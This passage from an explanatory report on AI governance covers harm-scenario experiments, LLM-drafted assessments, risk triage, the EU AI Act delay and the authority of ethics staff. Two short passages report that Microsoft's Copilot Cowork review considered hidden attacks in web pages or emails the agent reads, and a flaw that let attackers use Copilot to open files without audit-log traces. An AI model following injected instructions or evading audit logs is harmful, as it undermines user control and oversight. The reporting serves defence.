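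These are still large effects for such a small change. They remained significant after the researchers adjusted for experience, awareness of responsible AI and the time each person had spent on the first task. Reading explains little of the extra time, because two stories of about 175 words each take less than two minutes to read. Participants given ordinary stories mostly skimmed them, while those given sticky stories tended to argue with them, compare them with past incidents or ask for more. One participant, who works on code generation, began by saying of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest", and spent two minutes on the first task without listing any harms. After reading the stories, this participant called one very implausible but admitted that a model could perform worse on code written by people who don't use English.

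Five of the 29 turned out to be champions, and the stories made little difference to them. Only two participants openly rejected responsible AI, and both happened to get sticky stories, so there is no comparison group for the people the stories were most meant to reach. Because everyone saw stories only in the second task, practice or tiredness could also have affected the increases, although it should have affected both groups about equally.

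#### Does more time lead to better products?

Extra time helps only if people spend it on the right problems. Nahar and colleagues note that a long session can also be a sign of confusion, and that thinking aloud for a researcher may make people more thorough than usual. The new categories may partly reflect the stories' topics, since someone who has just read about stereotyping is likely to think of it.

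Choosing the most severe stories can draw attention away from more likely harms. A team that has just read about a disaster may neglect an ordinary fault that affects thousands of people. SMIRK's developers, for example, might spend an afternoon discussing an imaginary crash at a shareholder meeting and forget to measure how often the system brakes for no reason.

Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described steps such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, stricter labelling and extra safety filters. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had made no changes, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly and one had plans but had not acted on them. These replies are the closest thing to evidence of better products, but people who had done something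 had more reason to reply, and nobody checked the claims. One of the reported changes was a revision of a product's terms and conditions, which a team can make without changing the model.

Trying the stories takes little time. If a firm with 40 systems used them for two sections of each system's assessment, an extra 11 minutes per section would add up to about 15 hours a year. Finding a single serious fault early could easily justify that. However, the experiment covered only one session, and the effect may wear off as people read more alarming stories.

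### When a language model writes the answers

A language model that can write a story about a system can also fill in the form. In the earlier example, a team needed 50 hours to work through 100 requirements. If a model drafted every answer and someone spent six minutes checking each one, the work would take ten hours, and a firm with 40 systems would save 1,600 hours on the first pass. These figures are only an illustration, because published measurements of the hours saved are hard to find. The saving also applies only to writing: a model needs seconds to draft a paragraph about how SMIRK treats wheelchair users, but the team still has to get the pictures and run the test.

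The weak point of AI drafting is human review. In the DocML experiment, 16 people each worked with documentation that contained three planted inconsistencies, and together they fixed 19 of the 48, or about 40%. They were working quickly and hadn't been told to expect errors, but the same would be true of many people who approve AI drafts. If ten of the 100 drafted answers were wrong and reviewers caught 40% of the errors, six would remain in a document that looks complete. Today's models should make fewer mistakes than older ones, but reviewers may stop looking for errors if they rarely find any.

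An accurate draft can still do harm if the question was meant to make someone think. In the Nahar experiment, one participant with ordinary stories found the most relevant one and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it." Another wrote only that the harm was as mentioned in the generated scenarios. Both responses would have passed a check for empty boxes. The researchers saw such copying only among participants with ordinary stories.

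The risk is smaller for questions of fact. A model's version, the source of its training data and its latest test results are already in the company's records, and developers learn nothing by retyping them. Automatic drafting seems well suited to these questions if the entries link to the records. For questions of judgement, such as who could suffer from a mistake or how large a gap is acceptable, it seems safer for the model to offer objections or examples and leave the answer to a person, much as the NeurIPS assistant did. Many Farsight users also thought of new harms themselves after seeing generated ones.

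No study has yet directly compared giving teams prefilled answers with giving them the same material as questions. In 2024, Bogucka and three colleagues published a framework for prefilling impact assessment reports, so companies have a design they could try. A simple trial could give each version to different teams, then ask them to name the main risks of their system without looking at the form. Teams that had only approved a draft would presumably struggle to answer.

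### What lasts after the workshop

*Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) looked at the Data Ethics Canvas, which organisations had been using for years. The canvas is a single page from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, with 15 bubbles containing a few questions each. People downloaded it 3,525 times in 2024. A team typically works through it in a workshop, where engineers, managers and front-line staff discuss who the project could affect and what they could do about it.

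Worth and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had used the canvas since mid-2021. Most of them promoted it in their organisations, and seven worked for the institute, where two of the three researchers also work part-time. The interviewees were sympathetic to the canvas, as the researchers acknowledge.

Interviewees liked the canvas because it was short. One said of longer guides, "just by virtue of being called a book, I'm already put off". The questions also don't tell people what is right, which helped win over colleagues with no interest in ethics. But a page this simple relies heavily on whoever runs the workshop. Experienced facilitators removed sections, added cases from the team's own field and explained unfamiliar terms. People who used the canvas for AI found gaps, such as having no question about environmental impact.

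Several interviewees thought that a workshop of one to three hours was too short to agree on what to do next. Those who ran workshops for other organisations often didn't know whether anybody had acted on the results, and there was no formal evaluation of whether the canvas had led to change. Even so, two interviewees described projects that did not go ahead because the canvas showed they were too risky, and five described projects that did go ahead because the team found ways to deal with its concerns. These are recollections from supporters, but they suggest that an ethics review can sometimes get a project approved sooner, which would offset some of its burden.

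The effects seem to have lasted best where an organisation made follow-up compulsory. One interviewee used the canvas in a workshop to show senior staff why ethics reviews were worthwhile. The organisation then introduced mandatory reviews, with strict requirements to act on any concerns. Another interviewee created canvases for internal use, so that product managers could check how carefully people had thought about the questions. In both cases the lasting change was a duty, and the original canvas mainly helped to make the case for it. A third interviewee warned that ethics work which isn't part of normal operations "will end up being de-prioritised or de-funded".

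### Small samples and short sessions

The Nahar study appeared too late to be included in the review by Deng and colleagues, which has two controlled experiments, but one more experiment with 29 people doesn't change the overall evidence much. Its two-month follow-up survey was the longest in any of the experiments described here. The canvas study covers about four years, but it relies on people's memories and has no comparison group.

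Researchers work this way because companies are reluctant to let outsiders watch them develop products, and because a change to a product can take months. Bhat and colleagues wanted to observe developers over a longer period but found this infeasible because so few were using model cards.

A more convincing test would randomly assign whole teams to use a tool or not, then record something observable, such as whether the team changed its data, its model or its launch plans. This avoids asking raters how severe an imagined harm is, which they can't agree on. If 20% of teams normally make such a change and a good tool would raise this to 40%, researchers would need about 82 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A firm with 40 systems could put only 20 in each group, and could reliably detect only a jump from 20% to a little over 60%. Several companies would have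 to pool their results, and agree beforehand to publish them even if the tool made no difference.

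## How can requirements be matched to the risk and size of a project?

The firm with 40 systems in the earlier example makes every team meet all 100 requirements, whether the team's system brakes a car or sorts the firm's own server logs. Under a proportionate framework, the teams whose mistakes could do the most harm would have to do the most. Such a framework usually starts with triage, a short screening to decide how much further review a project needs.

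### From ten questions to a full review

Each team could answer ten factual triage questions, such as whether a mistake could injure anyone, whether the output affects who gets a job or a loan, and whether the system can act without a person's approval. Two people will rarely disagree about whether a project controls a car's brakes, even if they disagree about whether it "raises ethical concerns".

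One answer that indicates a serious risk should be enough to trigger a full review. If the firm added up points across all the answers instead, the pedestrian detector SMIRK might score as low-risk, because it makes no decisions about jobs, loans or medical care and doesn't converse with users.

| System | Deciding fact | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | A mistake can injure someone | All 100 requirements |
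| Lender's default model | A mistake can cost someone a loan | All 100 requirements |
| Marketplace recommender | It uses customers' demographic data, but they can ignore a bad suggestion | 40 core requirements |
| Tool that sorts server logs | It affects nobody outside the team | None |

If four of the 40 systems need the full review and eight need the core set, the other 28 can stop after triage. At half an hour per question or requirement, the first pass then takes 560 hours instead of 2,000.

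| Step | Systems | Questions or requirements each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| Core set | 8 | 40 | 160 |
| Full review | 4 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | | | 560 |

Updates still add 60% and set-up still takes 800 hours, so the yearly total falls from 4,000 hours to 1,696. A more cautious firm could apply the core set to all 36 systems that don't get the full review, which would bring the total to 2,592 hours, still about a third less than before.

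Triage helps a start-up with one product much less, because it doesn't reduce set-up time. If the product is low-risk, the start-up's total falls from 880 hours to 808. If it is high-risk, the total rises to 888, because the team has to answer the triage questions and still meet all 100 requirements.

### The price of a mistake in triage

If the firm wrongly clears one of the four high-risk systems at triage after ten questions, it will have a hazardous product on the market without a full review, and the skipped work will be recorded as a further saving of 80 hours a year.

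Such a miss is quite likely even if the triage is good. If it catches each high-risk system 90% of the time, the firm still has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of missing at least one of the four. On average, triage misses 0.4 systems and saves 2,304 hours, worth about €92,000 at €40 an hour. If a full review would have prevented the harm, triage costs more than it saves once a missed system does more than about €230,000 of damage on average. A single serious road accident could easily cost more than that.

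The firm can reduce this risk with little extra work by having a second person answer the ten questions again for the 36 systems that avoided the full review, which takes 180 hours on the first pass. If that person also catches 90% of the high-risk systems, and makes mistakes independently of the first, the chance of missing at least one of the four falls to about 4%. In practice, two people who read the same misleading project description tend to make the same mistake, so the second reader should look at the product as well.

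It also makes sense to send doubtful cases to the full review. Moving four more systems from the lowest tier to the full review would add 320 hours a year, but the firm would still use only about half of the original 4,000 hours.

### Reusing evidence and releasing in stages

Teams with similar systems can share some of the work. If the four high-risk systems use the same model, and 40 of the 100 requirements concern only that model, the first team meets all 100 and the other three each meet the remaining 60. The first pass for all four systems then takes 140 hours instead of 200.

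The second system still needs some testing of its own, as the team that reused its documentation for a supposedly similar dataset learned. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a more careful approach. The company based the safeguards for its image generator MAI-Image-2 on those for MAI-Image-1, but staff also reviewed more than 2,000 of the new model's images. They found very few that were potentially harmful, all of them ambiguous, and kept the existing safeguards.

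Releasing a product in stages limits the number of people a mistake can affect. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went to customers in an early-access programme in March 2026 and became generally available in June. A pilot like this can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a pilot with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. If it affects one in 100,000, the chance is 3%.

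A pilot also reveals little about people who aren't in it. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health, which answers questions using a person's health records, to selected American adults. Their experience would not show how well the service works for teenagers or in other countries.

A firm can also introduce the requirements in stages. It could triage all 40 systems and fully review the four riskiest in the first year, then add the core set of requirements in the second. This spreads out the work, and any delay affects the less dangerous systems.

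### Microsoft's sensitive-uses review

Microsoft has rebuilt its internal rules so that requirements depend on the product. Employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software gives them the requirements that apply. Core requirements cover every model, platform and application, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as when a system acts as an agent or holds long personal conversations. The company has also added quality checks on how teams classify their products.

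A product goes to the separate Sensitive Uses programme if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by setting priorities for access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights, for example through cameras that discourage public assembly

The programme has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same twelve months, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. If each review took 50 hours, the earlier figure for a full review, the work would occupy more than 70 people full-time for the year. At five hours each, it would occupy seven or eight. A company that releases products at this rate can hardly avoid some form of triage.

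Copilot Cowork needed a Sensitive Use review because it is an agent. One of the reviewers' concerns was attacks hidden in web pages or emails that it reads. Cowork now has to get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. By Microsoft's own account, then, the review changed what the product does. But the published totals are only case counts, so they don't show how often a review changed or stopped a launch, or how often triage sent a product down the wrong route.

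The NIST framework leaves more of the choice to its users. An organisation can draw up a profile, which is a selection of the framework's outcomes suited to a particular use. It can then compare what it does now with what it wants to achieve, and work on the differences. Because the framework is voluntary, the organisation can also remove differences by choosing an easier target.

### The risk classes of the EU AI Act

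The AI Act applies the same idea to a whole market. Its duties depend mainly on what a system is for.

| Class | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Ban | February 2025 (December 2026 for this example) |
| High-risk by use | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027, previously August 2026 |
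| High-risk as part of a product | Safety components in lifts, toys or medical devices | Much the same, combined with product safety checks | 2 August 2028, previously August 2027 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, generated images | Tell users or mark the content | August 2026, with some extra time for older systems |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Few specific duties | – |

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Cars have their own safety law, so the AI Act would mostly not apply to SMIRK directly, but the EU is to build similar requirements into that law.

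A system used in one of the listed areas can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The provider makes this judgement itself but must record its reasons before the system goes on sale, and the authorities can ask to see them.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

By July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, according to Euronews (2025). They wanted to give companies time to implement the rules reasonably and lawmakers time to simplify them. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

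The European Union's Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems. This had made the burden "heavier than expected". The argument is strongest for companies that were ready to follow a standard that was still unfinished. It is weaker for basic work that a lender can start without a standard, such as measuring error rates across groups.

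Delay also doesn't remove the work of complying. ACT, a trade association that had called the duties disproportionate for small companies, welcomed the extra time in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) but conceded that "Delaying a deadline doesn't reduce what compliance costs when you have to comply." It also warned that there were too few approved bodies to check all the high-risk systems that will need assessment, which the delay alone doesn't fix.

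Opponents focused on the people the duties were meant to protect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026) that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and would leave people without timely protection. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, added in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the proposal would undermine the efforts of businesses that had already prepared.

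The delay can have effects for much longer than 16 months, because systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the new duties, and would have a reason not to redesign it to make it fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

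The opponents did win on registration. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to enter systems in a public EU database if they judged those systems exempt from the high-risk class. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) presented a letter from 60 organisations and individuals, who warned that this would turn the law into a form of self-regulation to save each company about €100. The EU's data protection authorities also advised against the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

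The final law keeps registration but requires less information. This seems a good compromise, since a short public entry lets regulators and journalists see who has claimed an exemption. However, Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the database would not open until the second half of 2027.

Lawmakers also kept a weaker form of the duty to train staff about AI. Companies have to take measures but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Commission had expected the largest saving to come from ending this duty, so companies will probably save less than it estimated for the original proposal.

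One change reduces the burden by making it easier to test AI systems for bias. These tests may need data on people's ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law restricts. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data this way under strict conditions, and the Omnibus extends this to other developers and to organisations that use AI. They have to show that other data would not work, keep the sensitive data secure and delete it afterwards.

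### Teams that rate themselves low-risk

Every tiered scheme gives teams a reason to choose the lowest tier. In the example, a team that says its product is harmless spends five hours on the first pass, while one that admits the product is dangerous spends 55. A team can also end up in the wrong tier by honest mistake. The data scientist who told Nahar and colleagues that a project had no responsible AI concerns may well have believed it.

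*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers already relied on AI. Thirteen described a rush to adopt AI without proper attention to risk, 11 described too much reliance on good faith and assumptions, and five were confused about how the AI Act would affect them. The researchers found the participants through their own contacts and interviewed no machine-learning engineers, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common these problems are. But people in a hurry who don't understand the classes will often choose the wrong one, even if they mean well.

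Random checks help mainly by making teams more careful. If one of the 37 systems that avoided the full review is actually high-risk, and the firm fully reviews five of them at random, it has only a 14% chance of finding that system. The firm is more likely to find it by checking every answer that led to an exemption.

Triage also misses any system that nobody submits. The AstraZeneca manager who insisted that the unit had no AI projects presumably wouldn't have filled in a form for AI projects. A firm can avoid this problem by asking about all software that makes predictions or recommendations, then using the triage questions to decide which of it matters.

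### Risks that appear after launch

A system's risk can change after triage. A tool for sorting customer emails becomes more dangerous if a manager starts using it to rank job applications, even if the model stays the same. Firms can repeat the ten questions whenever a system gets new users, a new purpose, a new model or permission to do more on its own. If the answer to any of the serious questions is yes, the firm should do the full review, which takes another 50 hours, not just the usual 30% update.

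Other faults are present from the start but go unnoticed. In 2025, Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual trace in customers' audit logs. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the fault. Answering ten questions before launch would probably not have revealed it. The lowest tier therefore needs at least a way for outsiders to report problems and someone who must respond.

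### Models with no fixed use

Triage by purpose works badly for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list everything people will do with it. Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and the general assistant Copilot, receive more than 50 million health questions a day. In an analysis of Copilot conversations about health, nearly one in five involved somebody's own symptoms. A team that accurately described a general assistant as a tool for writing and searching would still have missed one of its most sensitive uses.

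One solution is to divide the review between a model's developer and the companies that build products on it. The developer tests for dangerous abilities that matter in almost any use, such as helping with cyberattacks, and each company reviews its own product's use of the model. Microsoft divides review this way for its own models and applications. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it adds that models with high or critical risk get further review before deployment.

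The division works only if the two companies share information. The Omnibus adds fines for suppliers and providers of high-risk systems if they fail to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This should help a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. It would do little for the Norwegian marketplace unless its recommender counted as high-risk.

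The AI Act uses the computing power used to train general-purpose models to identify those that might pose the greatest risks. Developers can report this number and regulators can check it, so it makes a good first filter. But it measures danger only indirectly, and the right threshold changes as technology improves. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold outdated and wanted it raised. Raising it would exempt more models from the strictest rules, including any that are dangerous despite using less computing power.

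### Small firms with dangerous products

Under the Omnibus, all small and medium-sized firms can now use simplified quality management and a shorter form for technical documentation, which outside assessors have to accept. Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover, can also use the shorter form. EDRi and BEUC opposed extending small firms' privileges to these larger companies.

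A company's size gives a reasonable idea of how much paperwork it can handle, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the company can do. Suppose a firm with ten employees sells software that screens two million job applications a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them. That is 20,000 people, far more than a large company could affect with a scheduling tool for 200 of its staff. Exempting the small firm from bias testing because of its size would save it hours of work, but applicants would be harmed by any bias the tests would have caught.

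The Omnibus is meant to prevent this. Under it, quality management should be proportionate to the provider's size, but a small provider still has to keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that the law requires. The ten-person firm could write a five-page quality manual instead of a fifty-page one, but would still need enough test data to find out whether its software rejects older applicants too often. That test costs about as much for a small firm as for a large one, so small firms also need outside help through shared test data, templates or supervised trials with a regulator. ACT had asked for more practical tools and templates, and complained that the Omnibus mostly changed the legal text instead.

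## Who must have the authority and the incentive to act?

The fairness rule for the pedestrian detector SMIRK relies on a safety manager who can delay a release. The rule works only if the manager can still do that after the sales director has promised the car maker a delivery date. At many technology companies, the people responsible for ethics can't delay a release.

### Ethics staff who can only ask

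*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies with about 6,000 employees or more. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff. One interviewee said nobody was antagonistic, but there was "pressure to get this thing out". But the ethics staff could not order changes, and they often had no budget for relabelling data or running a fairness test. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

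So they relied on persuasion. They found out who had influence on a team. Some avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. They worked most closely with teams that already cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, so the riskiest products may have received the least attention.

A director at one company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because a small team couldn't audit every product and launches had their own reviews. He was right about the small team's limits, which are a good argument for triage. He also said he had never noticed a fairness problem around a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard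 of a responsible AI team at their company.

Agreements based on persuasion last only as long as the people who made them stay in their jobs. Technology companies reorganise often, and one intern had three bosses in three months. With each change, ethics staff can lose the contacts they depend on and any record of what earlier projects tried.

Objecting can also damage a career. One man left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to find a serious fault just before a launch and have to tell a more senior team to stop. He saw nothing that would protect him if he did. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported.

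The researchers approached more than 150 people to get these 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The sample may therefore leave out some of the worst experiences, as well as people who were content and had nothing to report.

Engineers outside ethics teams describe similar limits. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research for the paper *Who Governs the Builders?* The engineers readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many felt unable to introduce safeguards they wanted. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

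Vlasceanu concludes that more training for individual engineers won't make the difference. That seems too strong. Other studies found practitioners who misunderstood fairness measures or chose thresholds arbitrarily, and those people could have the power to stop a launch without knowing when to use it. Engineers also have a reason to blame their employers for work the engineers themselves didn't do. The researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey.

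### What a delay costs the person who decides

A manager with full authority may still have little reason to use it. Suppose a further test of SMIRK would delay its release by two weeks and cost Company X €50,000. There is a 5% chance that the system contains a fault that the test would catch and that would otherwise do €2 million of damage. The expected damage without the test is €100,000, so the test is worth doing.

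The product manager loses a €10,000 bonus by missing the deadline. If the fault appears, there might be a one in five chance that anybody traces it to the manager's decision, which would cost the manager €50,000 in future pay. The expected loss from skipping the test is only €500 (0.05 × 0.2 × €50,000), so a manager who thinks only about money will skip it.

Company X may not want the test either. If it would have to pay only €300,000 of the damage, and injured pedestrians and their families would bear the rest, its expected loss is €15,000, which is less than the cost of the delay. Better bonuses would bring the manager's interests closer to the company's, but the company's interests would change only if customers, courts or regulators made harm more expensive for it. The calculation leaves out conscience, which clearly motivates many of the people in these studies.

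Company metrics make the problem worse. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described "North Star" metrics, the few figures, such as revenue or monthly users, that a company uses to judge its success. One intern's job was to look for proof that a social platform would lose more money by ignoring harm than by slowing down the activity that caused it. He never saw evidence that strong. Growth took priority by default because the product team didn't have to prove that its own plans were harmless.

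Senior managers may see no reason to change this. For *Implementing AI Ethics*, Agbese, Mohanani and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten executives, managers and consultants from ten Finnish software companies. The interviewees largely equated ethical requirements with the GDPR, which some of them dealt with almost every day. They saw little or no financial value in ethics beyond legal compliance. One said that customers wouldn't pay for it if they hadn't asked for it, and added, "I am not ready to build it". The researchers found the participants through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common this view is, but the view helps explain why ethics staff struggle to find a sponsor.

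### Owners and launch gates

The simplest remedy is to name an owner for each requirement, so that nobody can assume it belongs to another department. Companies don't agree on who that should be. *Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of ’who?’* (2025) draws on interviews with managers and developers at three companies. Each company approached the roles differently, and the study distinguishes four general ways to divide the work. Computer Weekly reported that the post of chief AI ethics officer has not become common outside large technology vendors, although 79% of executives call AI ethics important. In *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025), a governance body that enforces accountability ranks second among the motivators for ethical development. Rankings like this are evidence of what people think would help, which is weaker than evidence that products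 improved.

An owner also needs control over something, such as the budget or the release date. A product manager has that control but loses money by delaying, while an ethics officer has more reason to delay but usually can't. A launch gate deals with this by requiring both to agree. The team cannot release the product until a named person outside the team has confirmed that the product passed a particular check.

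*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) gives the best account of launch gates, based on interviews with 26 American AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Some of these companies had several checkpoints before a release, and specific people were in charge of approving each stage. One interviewee described the ethics review as another step alongside the reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Because product teams knew it was coming, they had to think about harms earlier. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question results that looked cherry-picked.

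Some of these gates began as voluntary reviews. Ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, and the reviews later became compulsory with support from senior leaders. The voluntary period gave the staff time to find out what worked before anyone had to comply.

A release gate may still lack the power to stop a launch. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures joined a major launch to help reduce its risks, and summed up the instructions as "You have 3 months before we ship" and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist also described a dispute over a generative AI product in which the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team made the final decision. It kept the feature because it would help sales, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

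Ahlawat and colleagues suggest checking whether a gate works by counting how often a product exceeds the limit on a bias measure and still gets approval. If ten of a company's 40 releases in a year fail the test and nine go ahead unchanged, the gate has little effect. If none ever fails, the products may be excellent or the limit may be too high.

Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences reviewing products at the idea stage, but many teams came to them after training the model, when a major change would delay the launch. A gate at the end therefore works better with an early review, so that teams know its conditions in advance.

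### Performance goals and escalation

If a team's goals don't include a requirement, the team will keep postponing it. Some of the ethics professionals Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that setting joint goals with product teams helped them get more consistent cooperation, though the study doesn't measure whether the products changed. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had been advised that getting the chief executive to adopt a main company metric for ethics would change everything.

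If a company pays a bonus for completed model cards, employees will complete the cards without necessarily acting more responsibly. It may be safer to remove the penalty for acting responsibly. In the SMIRK example, Company X could agree that a delay caused by a safety or fairness test never costs anyone a bonus. The manager would then lose nothing by testing, so even an expected loss of €500 from not testing would be a reason to do it.

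Staff also need a way to escalate disagreements to somebody more senior. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people who, with the help of some executives, had won changes that product leaders opposed. But support from one executive is fragile, and several interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews. One said the work of such teams could be "wiped out overnight".

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that competition weakens the escalation of ethical concerns at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, while their ethics structures remain visible. He relies on company documents, public statements and reports, which are poor evidence of how often executives overrule objections in private.

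A stronger route would bypass the product's own management, require a written answer by a fixed date and pause the launch in serious cases. Ali and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and warn against relying on individuals instead of collective action. Brookings' *Researchers united* makes a similar case for collective action by the people who build the largest models. Perhaps none of them can stop a release alone, and a company can replace those who resign. But a hundred engineers are much harder to replace than one, and they could organise, as workers at Amazon and Google have at times.

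### Pressure from customers and the law

The Finnish executives thought customer demand could make ethics profitable, as it had done with environmentally friendly products. One was sceptical of government intervention and believed consumers had the ultimate power. Customer demand can work when buyers can check what they're getting. A car maker could refuse to buy SMIRK unless it came with error rates for each group of pedestrians, and could insist on a contractual right to repeat the tests.

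It works much less well when customers can't judge the product or aren't the people it harms. A lender may be happy with a model that rejects too many good applicants from one group, because those applicants don't buy the model. Likewise, pedestrians don't choose the braking systems of the cars that might hit them.

In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, the law was the most effective way to get companies to act. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, it overrides "any amount of executive disgruntlement". In response to privacy and civil rights law, some companies had created whole teams to document models or make ad delivery fairer. Even laws that hadn't passed yet influenced priorities. The interviews took place before the EU adopted the AI Act.

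Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines. They also hoped it would settle questions they could not answer themselves. Engineers who tried a fairness toolkit would ask, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" But some interviewees feared rules that treated every company alike, such as a requirement that all platforms collect demographic data from their users.

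An expected law gives people less incentive to act if they stop expecting it. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, ethics staff who had been using the original deadline to get time and money presumably lost some of their best arguments.

### Concerns that fit neither compliance nor quality

Ethics staff who lack authority learn to present their work as something the company already wants. Ahlawat and colleagues found that, in ordinary times, it worked to present ethics as legal compliance or as product quality. Biased advertising can lead to a lawsuit, and a chatbot that insults people is a bad product. Staff can use these arguments to win support without a debate about what is fair. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product worth releasing.

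Ethical concerns tend to be dropped when they neither pose a legal risk nor help the product meet its goals. One manager on an ethics team said that if there is no legal risk and fairness would make the product perform worse, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road". As teams moved towards compliance, they had fewer resources for explaining decisions to users and giving users more control. An engineer at a social media platform wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because there was too little of it to affect the team's main goals.

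The argument from quality is weakest for small groups. In SMIRK, for example, if 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the team reduces the miss rate for them from 12% to 7%, the overall miss rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. A manager who looks at the overall figure will hardly notice a change that matters a great deal to wheelchair users.

Reducing a company's risk can harm the people an ethics framework should protect. Some companies block or alter outputs that contain certain words for identity groups. This prevents embarrassing answers, but it can also prevent a system from discussing those groups at all.

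A scandal or an election can briefly give ethics staff more power. During one high-risk period, an engineer designed a measure to distinguish types of sensitive content, and it led to a broader project. But if companies wait for a crisis, somebody may get hurt first. Interviewees said companies had known about some faults before they made the news.

Ethics staff would be unwise to give up arguments that work. Some interviewees also thought that product managers should make the final decision, because they have to consider a product's benefits and costs as well as its risks. This is a fair objection to an unlimited veto, since an ethics team that doesn't bear the consequences of delay may ask for too much of it. A company could compromise by reserving part of the ethics team's time for concerns with no business case, and sending disputes to an executive with no stake in the launch.

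### How symbolic compliance becomes law

Another problem with legal requirements is that organisations help to determine the meaning of the laws that are supposed to control them. Lauren Edelman identified this problem, called legal endogeneity, in American employment law, and Ahlawat and colleagues summarise her idea. Anti-discrimination law didn't specify in detail what employers had to do, so companies interpreted it themselves and created structures and procedures that looked like compliance but could leave discrimination in place.

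Ari Waldman applied the idea to privacy. The GDPR, for example, lets a company process personal data if it has one of six legal grounds, including its "legitimate interests". The law barely defines these, so the company's own lawyers and consultants can argue for a convenient definition. They also produce policies, forms and reviews. In Waldman's account, judges may at first only mention these in their decisions, then treat them as relevant to whether the company complied, and finally accept them as compliance. A company can then defend itself by showing that it reviewed its use of data, even if the review protected nobody.

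Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, saw privacy and security reviews as a model for AI ethics. Both views may be partly right. A compulsory review gets more attention than an optional one, but the fact that a company has one is poor evidence that it changes anything.

Ahlawat and colleagues expect AI law to develop in the same way if it stays vague. They recommend specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability, real penalties, and access for outside researchers and auditors. Applied to a few common requirements, their advice might look like this:

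| Rule that paperwork can satisfy | Rule that is harder to satisfy on paper |
|---|---|
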